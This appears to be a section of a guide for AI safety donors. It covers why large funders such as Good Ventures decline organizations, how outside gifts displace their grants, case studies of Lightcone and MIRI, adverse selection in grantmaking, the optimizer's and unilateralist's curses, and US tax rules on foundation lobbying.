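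## Why large funders decline some organizations

When a large funder refuses an organization altogether, it has no grant to cut, so *f* is zero. But some of the reasons funders turn organizations down suggest that *v* is low.

### Reasons for refusing

The table shows what each common reason for declining implies. The funging rate covers only the funder that declined, since other funders may still give less because of a donation.

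| Reason | Funging rate | Likely quality |
|---|---|---|
| Low expected impact | 0 | Below the bar, unless the funder misjudged it |
| Too little staff time | 0 until somebody reviews the organization, then possibly high | Unknown |
| Reputational or political cost | 0 while the policy lasts | Could be well above the bar |
| A donor's personal preference | 0 while the preference lasts | Could be well above the bar for donors with other preferences |
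| Conflict of interest | 0 | Often good, but its admirers may be its friends |
| Cap on share of budget | Below 0 until outside money meets the cap, then possibly high | Above the bar |
| Legal bar | 0 | Unknown |

Large funders usually decline organizations because they expect them to have little impact. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker wrote that millions of dollars, and possibly tens of millions, were available for one kind of work on catastrophic AI risk, but that after years of searching the team had found only a few opportunities above its bar. A donor who funds a rejected project doesn't replace money the team would have given, but the project probably does less good per dollar than the bar requires, unless the team misjudged it.

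Funders also rule out whole fields without judging each project. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gives an example in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI*, his January 2025 list of funding gaps. Good Ventures left nuclear security off its list of causes because the average grant there looked less cost-effective than AI work, but the average is weak evidence about the best nuclear projects.

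A staff shortage can end quickly. In the same list, Todd thought Good Ventures was probably underfunding technical safety nonprofits such as FAR AI, partly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire grantmakers. Open Philanthropy then hired them, and its technical grants more than tripled that year. For any nonprofit that gained from this, *f* may have risen from zero to a much higher value in a few months.

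Sometimes a large funder declines an organization because it has handed that kind of grantmaking to someone else. *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group* explains that Open Philanthropy passed most of its grants for effective altruism student groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism because these small grants took so much energy. Good Ventures was not leaving the area. A student group that Open Philanthropy rejected after that could apply to the Centre, whose grants could displace donations just as Open Philanthropy's had.

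Conflicts of interest are common in AI safety because most people in the field know one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't let evaluators recommend money for their friends, and in a typical round about half of them have had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, also worked part time for the Long-Term Future Fund, so for years Lightcone didn't apply there. Neither fact counts against Lightcone, but the people who know an organization best often have conflicts, so donors should discount their praise a little.

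Reputation and personal preference are harder to tell apart, and both played a part in the largest recent withdrawal of AI safety money.

### The 2024 narrowing

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one program. It planned to keep increasing its other grants but, by default, not to enter new causes in the near term. The foundation said that each area took up its leaders' time and energy, and that rapid expansion had spread them too thin. It wanted to pursue fewer strategies that its leaders believed in more strongly. It also said that the decision was its own rather than Open Philanthropy's and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that the foundation was very likely giving up significant opportunities.

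In a companion announcement for Open Philanthropy, Berger apologized to the grantees and called the field's dependence on one funder a structural risk. He expected the best remaining opportunities for other donors to improve, because Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention. His one example was research into whether digital minds could matter morally, a new area his staff had wanted to explore.

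Neither announcement listed the areas. Todd later named three in AI safety: many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on questions such as digital sentience, and groups linked to the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning well, many of whom worry about AI. He also named many think tanks outside the United States, but for a different reason. More than 20 of them were in effect declining the funder because they did not want to appear influenced by an American organization.

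Moskovitz answered questions about the decision on the Effective Altruism Forum. (He has since deleted his account, so the comments now appear as anonymous.) He said all the areas were probably valuable. For some years money had felt almost unlimited, and he had assumed everything else was too, including energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence. The cuts were in areas where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble. For example, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced that it deserved attention ahead of chickens or pigs. He preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it take over.

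Moskovitz also explained why he cut whole categories of grants. He first tried to remove individual grants, but his impression of a grant when he approved it did not predict whether it would cause problems later. He had once suggested giving the money to an independent regranter, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold Good Ventures responsible. In 2019, Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, but people in the city still blamed Moskovitz for Boudin.

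In the interview *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka argues that reputation was the main motive, and that Moskovitz became more worried about his public image around 2023 or early 2024. Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be obviously safe as well as good. A commenter on the interview, who admits to knowing little of the background, suspects instead that Moskovitz had a moral objection to supporting views he considered racist. Moskovitz complained that people kept reducing his reasons to public relations, and said he didn't want to find out that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed.

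Other donors can ignore harm that falls only on Moskovitz, such as hostile press or hours spent defending a grant, because it doesn't affect *v*. But every donor who cares about AI safety should subtract any harm to the whole field from *v*. Moskovitz thought that some of the harm fell on the field, because research on digital minds might lead people to think that AI safety is about machines becoming conscious and turning on us. Habryka replied that unusual ideas like these had attracted Tallinn and other major donors in the first place. Neither offered much evidence. Another commenter pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press had been about areas that Good Ventures was keeping, which suggests that the areas it dropped had done little harm to the field.

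Conservative think tanks are the clearest example of organizations that a large funder might decline because of drawbacks to the funder itself. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that some of them might do influential and helpful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures.

The effects probably went beyond the official list. Habryka reported that Open Philanthropy's staff had become more cautious in general, and Moskovitz accepted this and said he would try to reduce it. Habryka also predicted that staff would say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial", but not with Habryka's description of the change as huge. A reply to lukeprog points out that before 2024 Good Ventures had almost never turned down a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. A refusal therefore generally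 reflected the staff's opinion of the project, but after that change it was no longer safe to assume so.

Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025. It became willing to support work on digital minds and to consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy groups and some research on humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not regard this as a big change in practice, because it could already send many such projects to other donors.

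### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone runs LessWrong, the online forum at the center of the rationalist community, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley that it bought for $16.5 million and renovated for about $6 million. Most of its money used to come from the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Lightcone lost much of its funding in about two years. After FTX collapsed, it returned about half of what the Future Fund had given it and spent roughly another 15% on legal fees. Open Philanthropy had stopped paying for anything except LessWrong, and then Good Ventures stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone at all. Lightcone's budget fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million.

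The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept giving, but Tallinn and an associated organization had provided $1.7 million toward Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate, partly as an advance on later grants. Tallinn expected to pay out only half of whatever the evaluators recommended until Lightcone had repaid $1.29 million. This arrangement delays part of the displacement. If a stranger gives Lightcone $1,000 and the evaluators respond by recommending $1,000 less, Lightcone loses only $500 in cash that year, for a funging rate of 0.5. But it also repays $500 less of the advance, so it loses the other $500 later.

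There is some evidence that Good Ventures was refusing to fund an organization above its bar. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people doing work it valued what had helped them get there, weighted the answers by each person's expected impact, and compared the results with each organization's spending. By this measure, a unit of impact cost about $46 at LessWrong, $88 at 80,000 Hours and $223 at the Centre for Effective Altruism. After the break, Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on the earlier Lightcone grants, still said that LessWrong had been strongly positive for the field and would probably remain so for some years.

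But these judgments are about LessWrong's whole contribution, and the survey reached only people who were already in the field. Others are less enthusiastic about additional donations to Lightcone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000 in late 2024, largely out of gratitude, but thought that money beyond the roughly $3 million Lightcone needed to avoid big cuts would probably do more good elsewhere. Another critic argued that LessWrong draws good writers away from independent blogs. A third recommended against donating, partly because Lightcone rents its venue to people he thinks are making AI more dangerous.

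Individuals filled most of the gap. In 2023 Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, who both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, gave $1 million each. In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and asked for $3 million. It raised just over $2 million by the end of the campaign and about $3.1 million over the following year.

A year later Lightcone was again within a month of running out of money. Lighthaven almost paid for itself, with $3.2 million in revenue against $3.6 million in costs, but LessWrong and the other projects brought in little. Habryka said that if Lightcone raised less than $1.4 million, it would probably shut down and sell the venue. He said that with $1.4 million it would survive by borrowing against a building it owned, which would cost roughly $100,000 to $120,000 a year in interest and lost income. With about $2 million it could avoid the loan, continue as before,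 and take on another major project with one or two more staff.

Lightcone Infrastructure had raised $1,457,155 of its $2 million goal by June 2026, according to *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. It expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million, so the last few donations before that point may have mattered a great deal. The total may not include wire transfers and stock, which Lightcone also accepts.

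Lightcone was still operating in the fall, when it ran the first round of Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz pledged roughly $5 million to that round. Although his foundation would not fund Lightcone, he was willing to distribute money through a system that Lightcone had built, and the platform's 3% charge on his pledge would come to about $150,000.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI has recovered better. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted it $3.75 million over three years. MIRI later shifted from research toward advocacy, and Todd names both it and LessWrong as affected by the 2024 exit. The gifts that followed MIRI's 2025 fundraiser more than made up for the loss.

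If MIRI spends what it planned this year, it will finish 2026 with about $18 million, enough for another two years at the same rate.

Moskovitz's $10 million gift is hard to reconcile with a rejection of the rationalist community as a whole. He may have changed his mind as AI advanced. He may also object mainly to funding platforms, since Lighthaven hosts many outside events with speakers he might dislike, whereas MIRI mostly promotes its own views on AI.

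Either way, small donations to MIRI lost much of their value after his gift, even if they displaced no funding from Good Ventures. When the funging rate is low, a donation mostly adds to the organization's budget, but it does little good unless the organization needs more money.

### The claim of 2 to 5 times

If Good Ventures turns down good organizations, other donors should be able to do more good per dollar by funding them than Good Ventures does with its marginal grants. This is part of why Coefficient Giving claims, as mentioned earlier, that the AI safety grants it recommends to outside donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. A donated dollar would be worth 2 to 5 in the displacement formula if *b* is 1 and *f* is zero, compared with at most 1 for a fully displaced dollar.

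Coefficient does not give a calculation or name the organizations. It offers four reasons:

- Good Ventures declines some outstanding opportunities.
- Many policy groups need a mix of funders, or funders who fit their politics or region.
- Other donors can correct Coefficient's blind spots.
- The field as a whole has too little money. Philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change.

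Only the first two can explain the range. A field-wide shortage of money also raises the value of Good Ventures' marginal dollar, so it gives no reason to expect outside dollars to do better. Blind spots are a good reason to have independent funders, but Coefficient can't recommend a project it has overlooked. It can only recognize the mistake later, as when it praised the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund for backing technical work that Coefficient had been slow to support.

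The second reason may also involve double counting. Coefficient says many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source, so a dollar from another donor can release about a dollar from Good Ventures. As with the caps described earlier, the Good Ventures dollar would otherwise have done some good elsewhere, and it is unclear whether Coefficient subtracts that good.

Todd's list is a partial check on Coefficient's range. Todd, an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, estimated that organizations in the categories Good Ventures avoided could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high, meaning that donors had to turn down better projects. His range overlaps with the lower end of Coefficient's but does not support a figure of 5. His estimate is also a rough guess, and his employer had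 received Open Philanthropy money, though he based it on a different set of applications.

Coefficient stands to gain if donors believe the claim. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes its turn toward helping other funders as a major change of direction, and outside money has grown quickly since. The claim appears in an article that invites donors of at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. But Coefficient knows better than anyone what Good Ventures has refused, and the claim that its main funder's marginal grants are several times worse than the alternatives doesn't especially flatter that funder. The lower half of the range seems credible for the best projects that Good Ventures refuses, but it doesn't apply to refused projects in general, many of which Coefficient's staff also rejected.

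### Whether the claim survives 2026

Coefficient published the range in October 2025, before its spending on AI safety roughly tripled. The expansion lowers Good Ventures' bar, which makes everything else look better by comparison, but it also funds the best of the projects that Good Ventures had declined, leaving weaker ones for other donors.

Suppose Good Ventures avoids a category containing five projects that each need $1 million and do 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.5 units of good per dollar. Other donors have $1 million and fund the first project, so the next outside dollar does 4 units of good, four times a funding bar of 1. A year later, other donors have $4 million and fund the first four projects, so the next outside dollar does 1.5 units. If the bar has dropped to 0.7, that is still 2.1 times the bar. Coefficient's claim would remain true, but the outside dollar would do less than half as much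 good as before.

If Good Ventures starts funding the category, the advantage mostly disappears. This has begun to happen with digital minds and some right-of-center policy work. The day after Open Philanthropy announced the change, Coefficient's article still gave conservative groups as its example of a poor fit, so the reopening may be narrow.

Other funders have filled some of the gaps. According to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the Navigation Fund, which McCaleb endowed, took over funding for Rethink Priorities' work on insect welfare through 2026. That work is outside AI safety, but the group also seems to have lost significant funding for work on digital sentience. At the time, it had replaced only part of that money and had no long-term commitments. MIRI's funding gap has closed, while Lightcone's had shrunk by June but was still open.

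The gap for think tanks outside the United States has probably lasted longest, because Good Ventures can't close it by giving more. In October 2025, Coefficient was still advising that a group working on European policy benefits from having recognizably European funders. A European donor may therefore help such a group in a way that a much larger American grant could not.

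## What a large funder's refusal tells the next donor

Some of the AI safety projects that still need money have never been seriously reviewed, but funders with more time and better information have already turned down many of the others. A donor who looks for unfunded projects is therefore choosing from what remains after others have funded many of the best ones, which economists call adverse selection. How much this lowers *v*, the value of a project's next dollar, depends on how carefully the earlier funders looked.

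### The chance that a rejected project is good

Suppose 1,000 projects apply to a large funder, and 300 of them are good. The funder's staff read every application and fund 80% of the good projects and 10% of the poor ones, or 240 good projects and 70 poor ones. The rejected projects include 60 good ones and 630 poor ones. A random applicant has a 30% chance of being good, but a random rejected applicant has a chance of 60 in 690, or about 9%.

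In general, let *p* be the share of projects that are good, *m* the share of good projects that the funder misses, and *e* the share of poor projects that it funds by mistake. Then

chance that a rejected project is good = *p* × *m* / (*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*))

The error rates here are invented, but the share of applicants who get money is realistic. The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants from 878 applications (30%) in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) by Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund.

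Now suppose the staff have time to read only half of the applications and reject the rest unread. The unread half contains 150 good projects and 350 poor ones. In the half they read, they reject 30 good projects and 315 poor ones. Of the 845 rejected projects, 180 are good, or 21%. A rejection now lowers the chance that a project is good from 30% to only 21%, instead of to 9%. A donor who could find out whether anyone had read a particular application would learn much more, because the chance is still 30% for an unread project and 9% for one that the staff read and rejected.

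Donors don't choose projects at random, so the table shows the chance that a project is good when a donor has looked at it and liked it. The strong judge is as accurate as the funder, while the weak judge likes 60% of good projects and 30% of poor ones. Both judges' mistakes are independent of the funder's.

| Project's history | Chosen at random | Weak judge likes it | Strong judge likes it |
|---|---|---|---|
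| Never applied to the funder | 30% | 46% | 77% |
| Rejected by a funder that reads half of its applications | 21% | 35% | 68% |
| Rejected by a funder that reads them all | 9% | 16% | 43% |

Suppose a good project does 3 units of good per dollar and a poor one does 0.5, the funder's bar is 1, and there is no other funder to displace. A project matches the bar if it has a 20% chance of being good. If the weak judge likes a project that the funder has read and rejected, the judge should expect about 0.9 units per dollar, slightly below the bar. If the funder reads only half of its applications, the same judge should expect about 1.4.

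Even a project picked at random from those rejected after a full reading is worth 0.72 per dollar. A displaced dollar is worth only 0.55 if 45% of the freed money comes too late, as in the model described earlier. So even severe adverse selection need not make displaced giving the better choice, as long as the poor projects only waste money rather than do harm.

### What fund managers say about refusals

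The most detailed public accounts of refusals come from managers of the Long-Term Future Fund. Linchuan Zhang, who joined as a part-time guest manager, wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022) that he would not be surprised if the fund turned down more than half of its applications at first glance because they had no plausible way of improving the long-term future. When managers refused a project after serious consideration, they usually doubted that the applicant was the right person to do it. Zhang advises against spending long on any one application, since more time rarely changes the decision.

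These quick refusals differ from the unread half in the example because a manager who sees at a glance that a project is irrelevant has learned something about it. The next donor would probably notice the same thing, though. Refusals over personal fit are harder for the next donor to reproduce, and they are weak evidence of what else the applicant could do. Zhang notes that someone with a badly planned research project might be excellent at running an organization's operations.

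Zhang gives anonymized cases in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). An academic sought money for a line of research described as new in the application, but a respected scientist in a neighboring field told Zhang it was common. Another application had plenty of buzzwords and some endorsements, but Zhang and his colleagues couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Several applicants had produced mediocre results, or none, with earlier funding. In other cases, Zhang looked into rumors about an applicant and found enough warning signs about their integrity that he would not recommend a grant.

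Funders often can't publish their reasons for refusing a grant. Some of the evidence is confidential, and writing up a refusal takes time, can look like bullying, and might discourage good people from applying. Zhang also worries about information cascades, in which other funders copy a published judgment that was highly subjective. The fund used to publish more about the grants it did make, but Bergal stopped requiring managers to write detailed reports because evaluating applications already overwhelmed them.

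Donors sometimes assume that a large funder would support a project it has already rejected. Several told one of Zhang's colleagues that they had funded a project because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would support it and they could pay sooner. When the colleague checked, the fund had already rejected some of these projects.

The lack of a grant from a large funder is much weaker evidence against a project than a refusal. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. Open Philanthropy then had one person working full time on technical AI safety grants, and the grantmaker warned against drawing strong conclusions about any project just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it. Coefficient has many more staff,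 so the lack of a grant is probably somewhat stronger evidence now, at least for established groups that it has had time to consider.

### The optimizer's curse

A donor who compares many projects will probably overestimate the one that looks best, even if the estimates are unbiased. Each estimate is the project's true value plus some error, and the highest estimate tends to belong to a project with a large error in its favor. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

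In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. The average shortfall rises to 1.54 with 10 such options and 2.04 with 30.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Tim Nieman, a consultant, pointed out a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. The table gives some of the corrected figures, in standard deviations of the error, for three options with evenly spaced true values.

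| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1.

If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest one is still the best choice, and the donor's only mistake is to believe the number. But donors usually know much more about some projects than others. The remedy is to start from what a typical project is worth and move only part of the way toward the estimate:

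adjusted value = *a* + *k* × (estimate − *a*)

Here *a* is the average value of similar projects, and *k* is the variance of their true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Suppose similar projects are worth 1.25 per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A donor estimates that an obscure project is worth 3, but the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 2. Then *k* is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the adjusted value is 1.6. The donor's estimate for a well-documented nonprofit is only 2.5, but its error has a standard deviation of 0.5, so *k* is 0.8 and the adjusted value is 2.25, which makes the nonprofit the better choice.

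If a funder has read the obscure project's application and rejected it, *a* should be lower. If *a* is 0.72, the average for rejected projects in the earlier example, the adjusted value drops from 1.6 to about 1.2.

Large funders have the same problem. Coefficient's claim of 2 to 5 times, for example, is about grants that its staff picked because they looked unusually good. Unless the staff adjusted their estimates for this, the true range is probably lower.

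### The unilateralist's curse

Some projects could do harm beyond wasting money. Clumsy lobbying could turn politicians against AI safety, for example, and some safety research could help companies build dangerous systems sooner. If several funders consider such a project separately, one approval is enough for it to go ahead, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic funder.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model this with *N* well-meaning people who can each start a project of true value *V*. Each estimates *V* with an independent error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *V* is negative, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

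1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is less than *x*. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. One funder alone would mistakenly back the project 16% of the time. With four funders the chance that somebody backs it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%, although no individual funder has become any more careless.

Funders can correct for this without talking to each other if each demands a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four when true values also follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With four funders using a threshold of 1, the chance that somebody backs the harmful project falls from 50% to about 9%. A project with a true value of 1 would still get funded 94% of the time.

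The threshold is higher because a funder's decision matters only if everybody else has said no. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), a post for new grantmakers, applies the same idea to ordinary grants. If others could have funded a project, a donor makes the difference only when none of them wanted to, and they may have known something the donor doesn't.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. These people could share their information, raise their thresholds for acting, or hold a vote among everyone able to act and accept the result. A donor who can't organize a vote could try to guess the result.

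Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge an objection to their principle, that many valuable things in history began with somebody who ignored the majority. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority, so the principle could do harm where people are too reluctant to act. A later essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on the historical objection.

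AI safety funding may be such a case for many projects. Funders refuse good projects because they are short of staff and worry about their reputations. The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic person then decides. If a nonprofit needs half of its budget from each of two funders, either one can stop it. A small donor has little reason to defer to the majority on a project that could at worst waste money, but much more reason to defer on one that could damage the whole field.

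### When funders make the same mistakes

How much worse three refusals are than one depends on whether the funders judged independently. In the first example, a project that one funder had read and rejected had a 9% chance of being good. That chance falls to 2% if a second funder with the same error rates reads the application independently and also rejects it, but stays at 9% if the second funder merely copies the first.

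Large AI safety funders are probably somewhere in between. Their staff know one another and ask for each other's opinions, and Zhang accepts that well-coordinated grantmakers may be more likely to make the same errors. Mowshowitz expects new donors to give a lot of money by default to bureaucratic, conservative regranting organizations that make correlated mistakes.

Some rejected projects have done well. In a comment on Zhang's post, one of the people behind Manifold, a prediction market site, recalls that the project looked "pretty sketchy" when it first sought money. Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, and an effective altruism program in the Bahamas both turned it down, but ACX Grants, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, funded it. Bergal later listed Manifold among the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees that stood out to her. This is a single case, reported by someone who benefited, and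 it involves forecasting rather than AI safety. Nobody seems to have published a count of rejected AI safety projects that later succeeded.

Zhang reports a smaller example in which he noticed a few minor warning signs about an applicant and began to investigate, but another grantmaker funded the project first, apparently without the same checks. He is now reasonably sure that none of his worries came true.

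The Manifold commenter argues that funders should worry less about bad grants and more about missing great ones, as investors in young companies do. Suppose that of 100 projects, one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest are worth nothing. Funding all of them produces +600, while a filter that removes every harmful project but also misses half of the great ones produces +500 on average. If two projects are instead worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, funding everything produces −1,000, while the filter produces +1,000. The argument therefore depends on how bad the worst projects are, and the commenter's belief that the best ones outweigh them is an intuition.

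A refusal also means less when it was close. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a set of fictionalized grants that it had narrowly accepted or refused. They included $6,000 for a weekend project to replace parts of a language model with readable programs, and $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. The fund didn't reveal which it had accepted, but a donor who could find the narrow refusals would be funding projects worth almost as much as the fund's marginal grants, without displacing its money.

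### Asking who declined and why

A donor should ask an organization which funders declined it, whether they read the application, and when they declined, because funding bars change. In 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, it was holding applications that cleared its old bar but not its new one. A refusal from such a year may reflect the fund's lack of money more than the quality of the project. Donors should also ask what has changed since the refusal, because a project that has added a capable leader is somewhat different from the one the funder declined.

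Applicants don't always mention their refusals, and some may not know the real reason. The simplest way to find out is to ask the funder, as the 2026 post recommends, ideally with the applicant's permission. A funder who can't reveal confidential evidence can often answer a narrower question, such as whether the donor should look further before giving. Zhang writes that refusals stay hidden partly because donors don't ask.

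Grantmakers are busy, so asking one about a refusal is more reasonable for a $20,000 gift to an unknown researcher than for a $1,000 gift to an established nonprofit whose work anyone can read. The smaller donor can ask the nonprofit about the refusal and check its past results.

How a refusal affects the donor's decision should depend on the funder's reason. If the funder thought the research question was unimportant, the donor can weigh that argument and disagree. If it had concerns about the applicant's honesty, the donor usually can't check them and should probably give elsewhere. A vague answer falls somewhere in between, and the donor could fund a short first stage and wait for the results.

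Urgency is also a reason for care. According to the 2026 post, donors must sometimes act after very little investigation when the only risk is wasted money, but they should not reward people who hold back a request until there is no time left to check it.

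## Legal limits on foundation money and what individuals can pay for

US tax law penalizes private foundations for lobbying and forbids all charities to support candidates for office, but individuals may pay for both. An individual's gift to this work therefore doesn't displace foundation grants, although it may displace money from other individuals.

A private foundation, such as Good Ventures, gets its money from one or a few sources. Most AI safety nonprofits are public charities, which draw on more sources and face looser rules. Both are 501(c)(3) organizations under the tax code, so donors to either can deduct their gifts.

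### Foundations and lobbying

Section 4945 of the tax code (Counsel Stack, *Taxes on taxable expenditures*) puts a 20% tax on a foundation's forbidden spending and a 5% tax on any manager who knowingly approved it. If the foundation doesn't correct the spending, it owes a further 100%. The IRS lists lobbying and campaigning among the activities that trigger the tax.

Under the tax rules, lobbying covers only attempts to influence a legislative body, according to a letter from the IRS (2004). A foundation can therefore pay a think tank to press the Commerce Department for tighter rules on chip exports, but it can't pay the same people to ask a senator to vote for a bill. It can also fund nonpartisan analysis and technical advice to legislators under certain conditions.

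Foundations can also support public charities that lobby. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it spends a small part of its money trying to change state mental health laws. The foundation gives it a general grant with no agreement to use the money for lobbying, and owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on lobbying.

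According to the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation can give a particular project no more than the charity has budgeted for the parts that aren't lobbying. If a project costs $500,000, including $100,000 for lobbying, one foundation can give up to $400,000. A second foundation can also support the project, and neither has to consider what the other gives. If each gives $250,000, together they cover the whole project, including the lobbying.

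The budget also has to be believable. If the charity spends more on lobbying than it planned, the foundation owes no tax for that year but has reason to doubt the next budget. The letter describes a foundation that paid a second installment to such a charity and owed tax when the charity overspent again.

A donor to a charity that lobbies should therefore ask whether its foundation grants are for specific projects or general support. If its only large funder pays for a project under the ceiling, the funder can't cover the last $100,000, so gifts toward that part have a funging rate of zero. If the funder gives general support, it can cut its grant in response to outside gifts as easily as it could for any other charity.

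### How much a public charity can lobby

By default, lobbying may not be a substantial part of a public charity's work, and the law doesn't define "substantial". A charity can instead choose a fixed scale under section 501(h). It can then put toward lobbying up to 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million a year.

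| Charity's annual spending | Lobbying limit | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $2 million | $250,000 | 12.5% |
| $8 million | $550,000 | 6.9% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

A charity can spend at most a quarter of its lobbying limit on urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. It owes a 25% tax on any spending over the limit (OpenJurist, *26 USC 4911*), and may lose its tax exemption if it goes far over for several years.

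These limits allow a lot of advocacy. MIRI planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, so under the scale it could have spent up to $550,000 on lobbying. It could have spent the rest on books, interviews and videos about the dangers of AI, as long as they didn't take a position on particular legislation.

### The public support test

A charity that relies too heavily on one foundation can lose its status as a public charity. To pass the usual test, it must get at least one-third of its support from the public over a five-year period. Each donor's gifts count as public only up to 2% of the charity's total support, while grants from governments and from most other publicly supported charities count in full.

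Suppose a research group receives $10 million over five years, $8 million from one foundation and $2 million from many small donors. Only $200,000 of the foundation's money, 2% of the group's total, counts as public support. Public support is therefore $2.2 million, or 22%, and the group fails the one-third test. If the foundation still gives $8 million, small gifts have to rise to about $3.65 million for the group to pass. Public support is then $3.88 million of $11.65 million, or one-third.

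A group that fails the public support test two years in a row generally becomes a private foundation. It then owes the 20% tax on any lobbying, and other foundations must do more paperwork to fund it. New charities usually get five years before they have to pass the test.

In effect, the test limits a single foundation to about 69% of a charity's support if everyone else gives small amounts. As with the caps described earlier, an extra dollar from small donors can release money from a foundation that is holding back because of this limit, in this case $2.19. That makes the small donor's dollar worth about 2.6, compared with 2.0 under a cap of one-half.

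The limit probably binds rarely, because a charity with at least 10% public support can still qualify if it shows that it works continuously to attract public donations and that other facts, such as a board that represents the community, support its claim. At 22%, the group in the example could try this. Under this test, one foundation can provide as much as 92% of a charity's support. Charities that earn much of their income from fees can use a different one.

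Donor-advised funds offer another way around the limit. A public charity legally owns these funds, so their grants generally count in full as public support. If the family behind the foundation had given the $8 million through a donor-advised fund instead, the group's public support would be 100%, even though it would depend on the family just as much. In 2017 the IRS proposed treating these grants as gifts from the original donor, which would return the figure to 22%. A charity that relies on donor-advised funds to pass the public support test should check whether that proposal has become a rule.

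A nonprofit that says it needs small donors to stay a public charity may well be right. Donors can check its public support percentage, which most charities report each year on Schedule A of their publicly available tax return. Small gifts to a group at 60% don't affect its legal status.

### Advocacy groups, PACs and candidates

501(c)(4) groups can lobby as much as they like, and they can take part in elections as long as election work isn't their main activity. Donations to them are not tax-deductible.

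A foundation can fund a 501(c)(4) group's research or public education, but the tax code requires it to exercise "expenditure responsibility". Adler & Colvin's *Proactive Grantmaking Can Reach Beyond the Public Charity Grantee* (2017) lists the steps: an inquiry before the grant, a written agreement, a report from the group and a report to the IRS. The foundation must also make all reasonable efforts to keep its money out of lobbying. Many foundations without professional staff avoid such grants because of the paperwork.

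Suppose a 501(c)(4) group has a budget of $1 million, $400,000 of it for lobbying. A foundation could pay for the other $600,000. The first $400,000 from individuals displaces no foundation money, because the foundation can't pay for lobbying. But if individuals give $500,000, the extra $100,000 pays for work the foundation could have funded, and the foundation may cut its grant.

Political action committees, or PACs, raise money for elections. An ordinary PAC gives money to candidates. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money, including money from companies, but it can't give to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one.

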